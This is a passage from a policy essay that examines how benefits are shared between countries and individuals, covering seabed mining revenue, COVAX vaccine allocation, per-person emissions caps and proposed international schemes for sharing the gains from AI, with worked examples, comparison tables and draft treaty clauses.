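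There is also a political reason for the square root, since without it India would receive almost 28 per cent of everything, and the other members might not agree to that. A third version keeps the simple formula but adds a ceiling of 16.31 per cent and a floor of 0.01 per cent. The ceiling would cut India's share per person by about two-fifths. According to Cooper's *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a consultant's report for the Authority, the floor would give Singapore and Fiji the same $28,788 from a $250 million pool, although Singapore's average income is ten times Fiji's. Small island states may need extra help because storms and rising seas threaten them. A weight for vulnerability would target that help more accurately than a floor that benefits every small state, and a 2025 study for the Authority has already tried such a weight.

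The International Seabed Authority would have little money to share among its member states. Cooper cites a model in which one mining site pays the Authority about $90 million to $105 million a year, although a larger planned site might pay up to $285 million. The Authority would first deduct its own costs, recently about $13.5 million a year, and compensation for developing countries whose mines on land lose business. If $250 million were left, that would be about four cents per person in the member states. Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, a study for Greenpeace, conclude that the current proposals would return almost nothing to developing countries and that most of the value would go to a few companies. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but Cooper also expects direct payments to be too small to matter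 for most countries.

Spending the money collectively makes more sense than sending people four cents each, but it matters whom the spending helps. Cooper's main proposal is a Common Heritage Fund, in which the formula would cap each country's grants and governments would apply for money within that limit. The Finance Committee, which advises the Authority on money, wants such a fund to concentrate on ocean science and training. Some delegations suggested in 2021 that it should also pay for global public goods such as eradicating infectious diseases. An individualist would probably prefer spending on global public goods, since a child in landlocked Chad is more likely to benefit from the end of polio than from a marine research centre. The case for ocean science is stronger if future people count too, because the minerals won't grow back and the damage to the seabed may last.

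The seabed regime does worse on the other conditions. Cooper notes that with direct payments, most of the risk of misuse would lie with the receiving governments, and their own citizens would have to hold them to account. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee discussed setting objectives or conditions for how states use the money in July 2026. It didn't adopt any.

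Article 140 mentions peoples without self-government, such as the people of Western Sahara, but the draft formulas divide everything among member states, leaving these peoples no share. Ethiopia has never ratified the convention, so its roughly 130 million people would get nothing either. The formulas set no minimum for individuals. Cooper recommends publishing all grant decisions and points to the Adaptation Fund, a climate fund whose partners must have a procedure for complaints about harm from its projects. That procedure wouldn't help someone complaining that her village never got a project.

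No payments have yet been made under these rules. The Authority has issued exploration contracts but hasn't authorised any mining, and negotiations on the mining regulations will continue into 2027, as RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) explains. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a pause because scientists know so little about the deep sea, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

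The United States, which never joined the convention, is preparing to license seabed mining on its own. In January 2026 it published a rule that lets companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for an area of about 65,000 square kilometres in the Pacific. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the American route as arguably a violation of customary international law, and the Authority's secretary-general has said that unilateral mining would be illegal. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company hoped for a decision by mid-December. A company mining under an American permit would presumably pay the Authority no royalties, so "mankind as a whole" could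 receive nothing from the first seabed mine in the convention's more than forty years.

### Covid-19 vaccines and fair priority

COVAX was a scheme to buy Covid-19 vaccines and distribute them worldwide. The World Health Organization led it with the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, as *Voluntariness or legal obligation?* explains. *Just allocation of COVID-19 vaccines* (Herlitz, Lederman and colleagues, 2021) reports that by early 2021, 182 countries had joined and donors had put up about $2 billion to buy doses for 92 poorer ones.

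The plan was to give each country doses in proportion to its population until it had enough for 20 per cent of its people. Countries at greater risk would get more only after that. This is a great improvement on the square-root formula for seabed minerals, because a person in India adds as many doses to their country's share as a person in Palau does.

In *An ethical framework for global vaccine allocation* (2020), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argued that allocating vaccines in proportion to population doesn't show equal concern for people in different countries. Two countries of the same size would receive the same number of doses even if one had a much higher death rate, much as if a doctor split medicine equally between two patients when only one was seriously ill.

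The proposed Fair Priority Model for distributing Covid-19 vaccines among countries has three phases. Doses would go first where they prevented the most premature death, measured by years of life saved per dose. The second phase would also take account of poverty and economic damage. The third would give priority to countries where the virus was spreading fastest. Years of life saved are calculated using the same standard life expectancy for everyone, so the death of a forty-year-old counts as much in Malawi as in Japan.

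Suppose there are a million doses to share between two countries with equal populations. In the first, which has many old people, a thousand doses prevent one death, and the person saved would typically live another ten years. In the second, it takes two thousand doses to prevent one death, but the person saved would typically live another thirty years.

| Who gets the million doses | Deaths prevented | Years of life saved |
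|---|---|---|
| All to the first country | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| All to the second country | 500 | 15,000 |
| Half to each, by population | 750 | 12,500 |

Emanuel and colleagues' first phase would favour the second country, because they think dying early is worse than dying late. They also say that early deaths are more common in poor countries. *Combatting Covid-19* calls their model unethically selective and says it rejects the principle that lives have equal value. On that view, an eighty-year-old has as strong a claim to be saved as a fifty-year-old, which would favour the first country. Both sides count every person equally but disagree about whether to count lives or years of life.

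Dividing the doses by population is never the best or the worst option in this example, which is a reason to adopt it when governments can't agree on what to measure. *Combatting Covid-19* also objects that the model mostly concerns priorities within countries and has little to do with allocation between them. This seems mistaken, since the model ranks countries by what a dose would achieve in each.

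*Within-country age-based prioritisation, global allocation, and public health impact of a vaccine*, a modelling study, offers a more practical defence of the population rule. It found that with two billion doses available in 2021, dividing them among countries by population was both efficient and equitable. Within each country, it was efficient to start by protecting the people most likely to die. Every country has some people at high risk, so its first doses do a lot of good, and each further batch does less. Spreading a limited supply widely therefore achieves much of the benefit that a more complicated rule would be designed to achieve.

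Population figures are also hard to dispute, whereas infection rates change within weeks and depend on how much a country tests. A rule based on current deaths could disadvantage countries that had made great sacrifices to control the virus. Emanuel and colleagues could answer that a person at risk of dying isn't responsible for how her government handled the outbreak. That is right, but infection rates would still be hard to measure.

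Herlitz and colleagues nevertheless thought that the existing proposals would not achieve the greatest health impact. *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses* gives one example from schemes that bought vaccines centrally. Some territories received enough to start on lower-priority groups while others couldn't finish vaccinating higher-priority ones, so a healthy thirty-year-old in one place could get a dose before a nurse in another.

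COVAX's allocation formula mattered less than the small number of doses it applied to, because rich countries bought most of their vaccines directly from the manufacturers. By July 2021, low- and middle-income countries had 84 per cent of the world's people but had received only 53 per cent of the doses, according to *Optimizing global COVID-19 vaccine allocation*. High-income countries had received almost five times as many doses per person. In 64 countries the vaccination rate was still below 5 per cent, and some of the poorest could not protect their health workers. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until January 2022.

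COVAX went further than most agreements on the third condition. It reserved up to 5 per cent of its doses for people whom national programmes would miss, such as refugees and people living under armed groups. Aid organisations could apply for these doses without going through a government. But manufacturers wanted protection from lawsuits over side effects, which governments normally provided and most aid organisations couldn't, and the reserve delivered very little.

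COVAX also let people in the 92 poorer countries apply directly for compensation, without going to court, if one of its vaccines seriously injured them. This protected the manufacturers as well as the patients. People who never got the vaccine, however, had nobody to complain to.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO member states adopted in May 2025, comes closer to Emanuel and colleagues' position. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to offer the WHO a target of 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. The WHO is to distribute these products according to "public health risk and need", not simply by population, with particular attention to developing countries.

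"Risk and need" doesn't settle whether to prioritise saving the most lives or the most years of life. The criterion governs allocation to countries, which still decide whom to vaccinate first. The other 80 per cent is left to the market. Governments deferred the details to an annex they had yet to negotiate, and the agreement needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Even so, it is meant to secure a share of the supply in advance, which COVAX didn't have when it was competing with rich countries for the first doses.

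### National emissions targets built up from persons

Climate negotiators have to divide a burden rather than a benefit. If they base targets on each country's average emissions, a rich person in a poor country can escape any obligation because his neighbours emit so little. To avoid this, Shoibal Chakravarty and colleagues proposed in *Sharing global CO2 emission reductions among one billion high emitters* (2009) that each country's target be derived from a limit on individual emissions that is the same for everyone in the world.

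The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how each country's projected emissions are spread across its people, using data on how its income is distributed.
2. Put everyone in the world on one list, regardless of nationality.
3. Find the cap *c* at which total emissions would hit the global target if everyone above *c* came down to it and nobody else changed.
4. Set each country's target by adding up its own people's emissions after the cap. If person *i* emits *e*, the target is the sum of min(*e*, *c*), meaning the smaller of the two numbers for each person.

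Suppose two countries with ten people each emit a combined 200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and need to cut that to 140.

| | Emissions per person | Total now | Target with a cap of 12 | Target with a floor of 2 as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 2 people at 35, 5 at 14, 3 at 7 | 161 | 105 | 98.9 |
| Poor country | 1 person at 16, 2 at 8, 7 at 1 | 39 | 35 | 41.1 |
| Both | | 200 | 140 | 140 |

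Eight people emit more than 12 tonnes, seven in the rich country and one in the poor one. If all eight cut their emissions to *c* tonnes each, total emissions are 8*c* + 44, where 44 is what the other twelve people emit. Setting this equal to 140 gives a cap of 12 tonnes. The rich country then has to cut its emissions by 56 tonnes and the poor country by 4.

A rule based on average emissions would probably exempt the poor country, where the average is only 3.9 tonnes. The man there who emits 16 tonnes would then have no obligation, while five people in the rich country who emit 14 tonnes would. An equal percentage cut would instead require the poor country to reduce its emissions by 30 per cent, which it might do by taking electricity away from people who emit one tonne.

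The last column adds a floor, so that everyone can emit at least 2 tonnes. This gives the seven poorest people another 7 tonnes between them, so the cap has to fall to about 11.1 tonnes to keep total emissions the same. The poor country is now allowed to emit slightly more than before, even though its richest resident must cut his emissions further.

Chakravarty and colleagues applied the method to projections for 2030. To bring emissions down from about 43 billion tonnes to 30 billion, the cap would have to be about 10.8 tonnes a person. About 1.13 billion people would be above it, split roughly equally among the United States, the other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), China, and the rest of the world. Guaranteeing everyone at least one tonne lowered the cap only to about 10.3. The poorest people emit so little that letting them use more energy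 would barely affect the effort to cut emissions.

The method depends on estimates because nobody records each person's emissions. It assumes that emissions follow income fairly closely, so it can't distinguish a wealthy cyclist from a wealthy man with a private jet. It also ignores past emissions, so it treats a country that grew rich by burning coal for 150 years the same as one that started recently. Accounting for historical responsibility would require a further adjustment.

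A more serious limitation for ethical individualism is that the cap on individuals is used only to calculate a national total, which the government can meet however it likes. The rich country in the example could leave its two biggest emitters alone and tax heating fuel for everyone else. Chakravarty and colleagues' formula satisfies the first condition better than any of the others, but by itself it does nothing to satisfy the second.

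Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own emissions target, and there is no common formula for dividing emissions cuts among individuals or states.

The same approach could be used in reverse to share a benefit, although Chakravarty and colleagues didn't propose this. Suppose a fund has 33 units to share between two countries. Country A has one person with an income of 4 and nine with incomes of 20 or more. Country B has six people with incomes of 2 and four with incomes of 10. The money is used to raise the lowest incomes to the highest minimum the fund can cover. Raising the seven poorest people to a level *f* costs (*f* − 4) + 6(*f* − 2), which equals 33 when *f* is 7. Country A is due 3 units and Country B is due 30. Country A receives a share despite its high average income because one of its people is poor.

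A formula that gives governments more money when their people are poorer could encourage them to keep people poor. The fund could reduce that incentive by basing each country's share on incomes in a past year, as long as it updated the figures often enough to reflect new poverty. It could also stop paying governments whose poorest people were no better off. A formula based on individuals therefore still needs surveys to check what happens after the money arrives.

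### What states have accepted and what they have resisted

Researchers proposed the individual cap and governments have not agreed to it, so its column in the table below shows only what a formula can do.

| Condition | Seabed minerals | COVAX | Individual emissions cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts persons | Only partly, since people in large economies count for less | Yes, at first without regard to risk | Yes |
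| Passes through to people | Left to governments so far | Governments ran the vaccinations | Left to governments |
| Covers people without a willing or recognised state | Mentioned in the treaty but missing from the formulas | Up to 5% of doses reserved, few delivered | No separate provision |
| Sets a minimum | No | Doses for 20% of each population | Optional floor of one tonne |
| Lets individuals find out and complain | Proposals only | Compensation for injuries, not for missed doses | No |

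States have accepted that population should affect what a country gets, and that poorer countries and those at greater risk should get more. They wrote the needs of developing countries into the Law of the Sea Convention and the Pandemic Agreement. At least before there was any money to share, they also endorsed generous language about humanity as a whole.

States have been less willing to accept a common rule for sharing resources when they could get those resources for themselves. Rich countries supported COVAX, the vaccine-sharing program, while outbidding it for vaccines. The United States helped negotiate the seabed regime but did not join it. Even an agreement with an excellent formula for sharing benefits can do little for people if it covers only what the strongest states don't take for themselves.

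Governments have also resisted rules about what happens inside their borders. Understandably, they find a population-based formula easier to accept, since it only sets how much they receive, while conditions on spending limit what they can do with it and a right to complain lets their own citizens challenge them. They can also give respectable reasons for resisting, since poor countries have long experience of donors who attach conditions for their own benefit.

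This resistance has exceptions. The 46 members of the Council of Europe allow individuals to take them to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind them. The World Bank has had an Inspection Panel since 1993, which takes complaints from people who think a Bank project has harmed them. Both mostly deal with harm and mistreatment, so letting people complain that they didn't receive their share would go further. But a government that dislikes a fund's terms can refuse the money, which makes those terms easier to defend than rules imposed from outside.

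The governments most likely to refuse strict terms are the ones that treat their people worst. If North Korea turned down a payment because it required household surveys, the fund would have kept to its rules, but North Koreans would receive nothing. An agreement that sets strict terms for governments therefore needs a reserve for people whose governments refuse, and someone other than a government to accept legal liability when the reserve pays out.

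## Proposed agreements between states on the benefits of AI

No treaty yet divides the gains from AI, but researchers and United Nations officials have proposed several ways for states to share them. These proposals are known as benefit sharing, a term for deliberate efforts to widen international access to the economic and other benefits of AI.

Early proposals would commit states to very little, though later ones are more specific. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty mainly about limiting the computing power used to train AI, each state promises to work in good faith towards distributing benefits "globally". *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a single international AI project, calls for scientific breakthroughs to be "shared equitably among nations". A government could meet either commitment without making any poor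 family better off.

### What states could share

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, published a broad survey of the options. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort them by what changes hands:

- *Resources for building AI*, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods.
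- *Access to finished systems*, through cheaper subscriptions, subsidies or models that anyone can download.
- *Money*, such as part of AI companies' profits or of the taxes on them.

Computing power, access to AI and money reach different people. Computing power first benefits the developers who know how to use it, and other citizens gain only if those developers build something useful. Access benefits people with a device, a connection and some skill. Money can go directly to those who need it most, and they can spend it on things unrelated to AI.

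Dennis and colleagues find three motives behind calls for benefit sharing. One of them, inclusive growth, is mainly about individuals, since it starts from the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty and the workers whose jobs AI may replace. But the target group is low- and middle-income countries, those with an average income of $14,005 or less in 2023, so it includes wealthy people in Kenya but not workers in Italy who have lost their jobs.

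Another motive is technological self-determination, defined as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its people's values and needs. People have an interest in this, but a government could acquire the capacity and use it to read their messages. The remaining motive is geopolitical. States that lead in AI may share benefits to win allies, sell their technology abroad or persuade others to follow safety rules. Here the welfare of people in the receiving country is at most a side effect.

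The survey also covers five obstacles. Benefit sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway. It may be intractable, because those who would pay have little to gain. Only five of 31 donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Sharing may also put dangerous capabilities into more hands. Leading states may refuse to share anything they consider strategic. They may also use sharing to coerce others, for example by letting a country's public services depend on an AI system and then threatening to cut off access.

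The worry about redundancy is much more convincing for countries than for people. By January 2025, the leading chatbots were available in most countries. But a study cited by Dennis and colleagues found that 47 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa's cities had Internet access, compared with 12 per cent in the countryside. A $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Free versions existed, but even where a chatbot is available, as in Ethiopia, most people may be unable to use it.

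Dennis and colleagues ask whether states should get equal shares, whether resources should be allocated by population, and whom to trust with distribution within a country, but they leave the answers to future negotiations. Whether benefit sharing passes the five-part test depends almost entirely on those answers.

### The Oxford framework

In December 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025). It defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

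Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) contains four recommendations for the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. ("Global Majority" is a term for the countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, where most people live.) Governments would:

- build a public infrastructure of open models and multilingual data,
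- commission a review of how AI helps and harms people in these countries once it is in use,
- adapt intellectual property rules, for instance by pooling patents as health agencies have done for medicines, and
- form coalitions around shared needs, such as computing power or reliable electricity.

The proposed infrastructure includes credits for computing power, but none of the recommendations would redistribute money. The group's requests to governments at the summit therefore left out the first pillar.

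Open models do unusually well on the test's third condition, which concerns people without a willing or recognised state. A refugee with a phone could use a health assistant in her own language without her government's permission. But a developer can't recall a model after releasing it, so this recommendation conflicts more with the pillar on dangerous capabilities as models become more capable. Open models also don't help people who are offline, and the group doesn't suggest a minimum that everyone should receive.

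The proposed review could help with the second condition, that benefits reach people. It would cover harms such as biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling work, which national totals miss. To satisfy an ethical individualist, the review would have to report who gained and who lost *within* each country, which the recommendation doesn't require.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has made a much more ambitious proposal for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is defined here as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up a worldwide satellite communications network in the 1960s. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is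 a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty, presented as a work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its details. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Large companies and other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) sets out an alternative in which private companies would stay in charge and investors worldwide could buy shares.

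The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Later members could buy 23 per cent, and the last 10 per cent would belong to all countries "in good standing". Votes would be allocated by equity, but companies would get none. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the fuller version of the proposal, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

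A country outside the project stays in good standing if it doesn't train very large models without permission or attack members. Its rewards include a share of the profits, the right to buy access to some models and trade in AI products, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it loses its good standing, it loses all AI-related trade. Deciding whether a country has lost its good standing counts as a major decision. The founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over two-thirds, so they could decide which outside countries receive these rewards without anyone else's vote.

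Half of the 10 per cent goes to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. If the project distributes $1 trillion of profit a year and all 193 UN member states are in good standing, each country gets about $259 million a year, plus $6.25 for each of its people.

| | Population | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| Palau | 18,000 | $14,400 |
| Luxembourg | 680,000 | $387 |
| Burundi | 14 million | $25 |
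| India | 1.46 billion | $6.43 |

Luxembourgers would get more than fifteen times as much as Burundians, who are among the world's poorest people. If the whole pool were divided by population, each person would get $12.50, and people in every country with more than about 41 million inhabitants would be better off. The American stake would be worth about $1,500 per American, but the United States would have to invest in proportion, while outsiders would get their shares free.

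Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) rejects one vote per country because it would give people in small countries far more power than Americans, in a way that seems arbitrary. The same objection applies to the draft's equal split of profits between countries. The paper also rejects one vote per person, because after AGI a country could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. It therefore favours fixed voting weights. The population-based part of the profits has the same weakness, but the draft doesn't specify which year's population would count.

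The main reason for paying outsiders is to discourage them from stealing models, racing or threatening war, with fairness and better lives given in brackets as a further reason. The proposal calls its small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision. That may well be right, and avoiding an AGI dictatorship matters a great deal to individuals. It could do more for a farmer in Burundi than $25 a year. As a scheme for sharing profits, though, the proposal sends money to governments without any provision for how they use it.

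### The UN's proposed $3 billion fund

In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of financing AI skills and infrastructure in developing countries. The UN's *Objective 5.9* shows that governments hoped for money particularly from companies and philanthropists. At a summit in India in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems". Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026) quotes him as saying that this is less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue.

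The sum is only about 45 cents for each of the roughly 6.7 billion people in developing countries. That is far too little to pay individuals, so spending it on shared goods makes sense. For example, a good speech dataset for a neglected language might cost a few million dollars and help millions of people.

Raising even $3 billion may be difficult. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes three possible sources, all voluntary: large technology platforms could give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of certain transactions, digital asset exchanges could contribute, or development banks could co-finance the fund. To raise $3 billion, platforms would need $6 trillion of qualifying transactions at the top rate or $30 trillion at the bottom rate.

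As of early December 2026, no pledges or launch seem to have been announced. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to raise the money. Governments will next discuss AI at the UN's global dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. As an alternative, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks.

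Guterres told the Indian summit that AI "must belong to everyone". In Shanghai in July, he urged governments and companies to make sure that it benefits all countries, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The fund could still be designed to benefit either people or countries. The UN's financing report suggests paying grants only when recipients achieve agreed outcomes. If the outcome is the number of rural patients correctly diagnosed, the fund would partly meet the second condition. If it is a new data centre, a government could earn the grant without helping any patients.

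| Condition | Oxford framework | Intelsat for AGI | UN fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts persons | No formula | Half of outsiders' 10% goes by population | No formula announced |
| Passes through to people | A review could provide evidence | Left to governments | Possible, if grants depend on results for people |
| Covers people without a willing or recognised state | Open models could reach some of them | No, they lose out if their government isn't in good standing | No separate provision announced |
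| Sets a minimum | No | No | No |
| Lets individuals find out and complain | No | No | No procedure announced |

### Why shares follow bargaining power

A government can share benefits because people elsewhere need them or because it wants something in return. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues for the second, strategic kind of sharing, in which the United States offers money or monitored access to its best models in order to secure international agreements. Dennis and colleagues compare this bargain to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

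Suppose a country could get *d* by refusing to cooperate with the leading state, and its cooperation is worth *v* to the leader. A deal is possible if *v* is at least as large as *d*, and the leader's payment to the country will be between the two. If they split the difference, the payment is (*d* + *v*)/2.

| Imaginary country | People | *d* | *v* | Payment | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
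| Rich, makes essential chip equipment | 18 million | $20bn | $30bn | $25bn | $1,389 |
| Middle-income, courted by a rival power | 50 million | $3bn | $5bn | $4bn | $80 |
| Poor, with no chips and no rival interested | 20 million | $0 | $0.1bn | $0.05bn | $2.50 |

The formula doesn't include need. If anything, poverty lowers the payment, because a government without the money to pay its nurses can't hold out for a better offer.

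A safety agreement could spread the gains from AI more widely than an alliance would. If one unmonitored data centre could endanger everyone, the leading AI state needs every country that could host one to join, so even a poor country could bargain for a share by threatening to refuse. But few poor countries have enough advanced chips to make that threat credible today.

States already share the benefits of AI strategically. In 2024, the United States pledged $100 million for access to AI and skills in developing countries. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries in July 2026, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that geopolitical rivalry, particularly between these two countries, significantly affects how the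 benefits of AI spread.

The United Arab Emirates launched a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa in November 2025. A year later, more than 10 per cent of the money was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). Project inquiries had exceeded $1 billion, and Emirati exporters were asking the country's export finance office for money to expand into African markets. The office can lend directly to governments that buy Emirati products. Abu Dhabi's development fund will also monitor its projects by satellite, which can show whether a clinic has been built but not whether it is staffed.

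### Whether strategic sharing is better than nothing

States that share the benefits of AI for strategic reasons can still help people who would otherwise get nothing. If a child recovers because a clinic bought a diagnostic system on Emirati credit, the child's mother has no reason to care about the lender's motives. An individualist must compare this result with the likely alternative, which is seldom a generous grant based on need. Sharing out of self-interest may also last longer than sharing out of generosity, since most rich countries miss their aid target but tend to keep agreements that protect their own security.

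A powerful state's interest in sharing AI can also disappear. Western aid fell in the 1990s once there was no Soviet Union to compete with. Similarly, a country that receives AI because two powers are competing for its support could lose it when one of them wins.

A more serious objection is that some people may end up worse off than if their government had received nothing. A leading state that wants votes, bases or export controls needs a cooperative government, and it may not care whether that government treats its people well. AI is also more useful to a bad ruler than most kinds of aid. A ruler can already spend oil money on policemen, but they may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI systems could monitor phones and run ministries, so the ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer people. If foreign payments also replace taxes, the ruler has little to lose by ignoring the public.

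The argument that something is better than nothing therefore has to be made separately for each benefit. It is strong for malaria drugs and for a narrow AI system that reads chest X-rays. It is weaker for unrestricted cash to an unaccountable government, and weakest for powerful general-purpose models and the computing power to run them, because a government can use the same system to schedule vaccinations or to identify protesters.

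Dennis and colleagues report another risk of sharing technology. In some models of AI competition, it could narrow the gap between rivals and encourage the laggard to race. Cash paid to individuals avoids most of this danger, and it does more than other forms of sharing to bypass a bad government. But governments on both sides may want it least, since the donor sells no technology and the recipient government controls no money.

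### The dilemma of conditions

A fund could protect people by requiring governments to prove that the benefits reach them. But Dennis and colleagues warn that letting outsiders decide how a country allocates resources raises legitimate concerns, especially when the sums are large. Rawls and Miller would add that a people should govern its own affairs. If the fund instead leaves the decision to those governments, leaders may give the money to their friends.

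Suspicion of some donor conditions is justified. Requiring a recipient country to use the donor's cloud services, or not to develop competing models, mostly benefits the donor. Monitoring shared computing power may make everyone safer, but it still gives the donor leverage over the recipient. Requiring the recipient to survey households and publish the results mostly helps its own citizens and gives the donor very little.

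Self-determination is also a weaker objection to that last requirement than it seems. It protects a people's control over its collective life, and a president who hides the accounts is not exercising that control on the people's behalf. Where voters and courts hold a government accountable, a fund can accept the country's own audits and add few conditions. The case for outside conditions is therefore strongest for governments with the least claim to speak for their people, though these governments are also the most likely to reject the agreement.

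Suppose a fund has $10 billion for 100 million people in several countries, or $100 each, and 20 million of them live under governments that are not fairly honest. Without conditions, 20 per cent of the money meant for those 20 million reaches them, compared with 65 per cent in the other countries. Strict conditions raise the figure in the other countries to 80 per cent, but the less honest governments refuse to join. The fund can then give the refused money to people in the other countries, or hold it in reserve for outside agencies to deliver, in which case 30 per cent reaches the 20 million.

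| Terms | 80 million people under governments that would accept | 20 million people under governments that would refuse | Total reaching people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conditions | $65 each | $20 each | $5.6bn |
| Strict, refused money goes to others | $100 each | $0 | $8.0bn |
| Strict, with a reserve | $80 each | $30 each | $7.0bn |

Someone who looks only at the total would abandon the 20 million. But the reserve leaves everyone better off than having no conditions would, so the dilemma is not always as bad as it looks. This depends on the agencies delivering more than the refusing governments would have, and a government that shuts its borders could reduce the $30 to nothing.

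Conditions would also be less insulting if they applied to every party. If Malawi has to show how its share of the gains affected its poorest families, the United States could publish a survey showing the same for its own share. American politicians would probably object, which would give them some idea of how Malawians see such conditions.

### Clauses that would come closest

A treaty that tried to meet all five conditions might contain clauses like these.

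1. *Contribution.* Each party pays a fixed percentage of the AI profits earned by its companies, starting before anyone knows who will win. States can agree more easily on a rule when they are unsure which side of it they will be on.
2. *Shares.* Each country's share is the sum of what its residents need to reach a common minimum, based on incomes in a recent year. Where the data are too poor, population and average income stand in for the sum. No country gets a fixed amount for being a country.
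3. *Order of payment.* The fund brings everyone up to the minimum before it pays for anything else. It can count a clinic or a power line towards the minimum, as well as cash.
4. *Evidence.* Independent surveys in every country, including those that pay, report what different groups actually received, with separate results for women, minorities and remote districts.
5. *Reserve.* If a government refuses the terms or excludes some of its people, their share goes into a reserve. Approved agencies spend it, and the fund accepts legal liability for them.
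6. *Continuity.* Suppliers can't withdraw AI services from hospitals, schools or payment systems because of an unrelated dispute, and must give long notice in any other case. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from a network of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends binding access rights and continuity clauses to protect countries from losing supply.
7. *No persecution.* No party uses shared AI to persecute people. Forethought's draft contains a promise by members not to use AI to persecute people on their own soil, and this clause would bind recipients as well.
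8. *Complaints.* Anyone can look up what the fund paid for in their district and complain to an independent panel, in their own language and without going through their government.

Strategic donors would dislike the second clause most, because it removes their freedom to reward friendly states. One solution is to let them make separate deals in addition to their contribution. Donors would still benefit from joining, because a jointly financed fund can secure worldwide cooperation on safety for less money than dozens of bilateral deals.

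Even with all eight clauses, nobody could force the United States or China to pay. The fund could stop supplying services to a country that fell behind on its payments, but the countries with the most to contribute need those services least. A complaints panel could find that a minister had cheated a village and still have no power over him or her. Surveyors can't interview people in a country that won't let them in, and a Rohingya family with no papers might never learn that it had a share. The clauses also don't settle how large the contribution should be. If it were 1 per cent of profits, the fund could follow every rule in the treaty while nearly all the gains from AI stayed with the people who already owned it.

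## Proposals that pay individuals or give them ownership

Without a treaty, a company can give away its shares, and a parliament can tax AI firms and send people the proceeds. Philosophers and AI researchers have designed schemes that would pay everyone in the world. American politicians and companies announced several other schemes in 2026, but most either cover only Americans or leave open who would benefit.

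### Steiner's equal shares and Pogge's dividend

In the 1990s the philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a global fund that would pay every person the same amount. He starts from the libertarian premises that people own themselves and what they make. But nobody made the land or the oil under it, so Steiner thinks everyone has an equal claim to their value. Whoever holds a site would pay the fund its rental value, minus the part that comes from improvements. If a plot in central Tokyo rents for $100,000 a year and the building accounts for $60,000 of that, the holder would owe $40,000. The holder of a plot in the Sahara would owe almost nothing. Crowded countries with cheap land would gain overall, and thinly populated ones with oil would pay more than they received.

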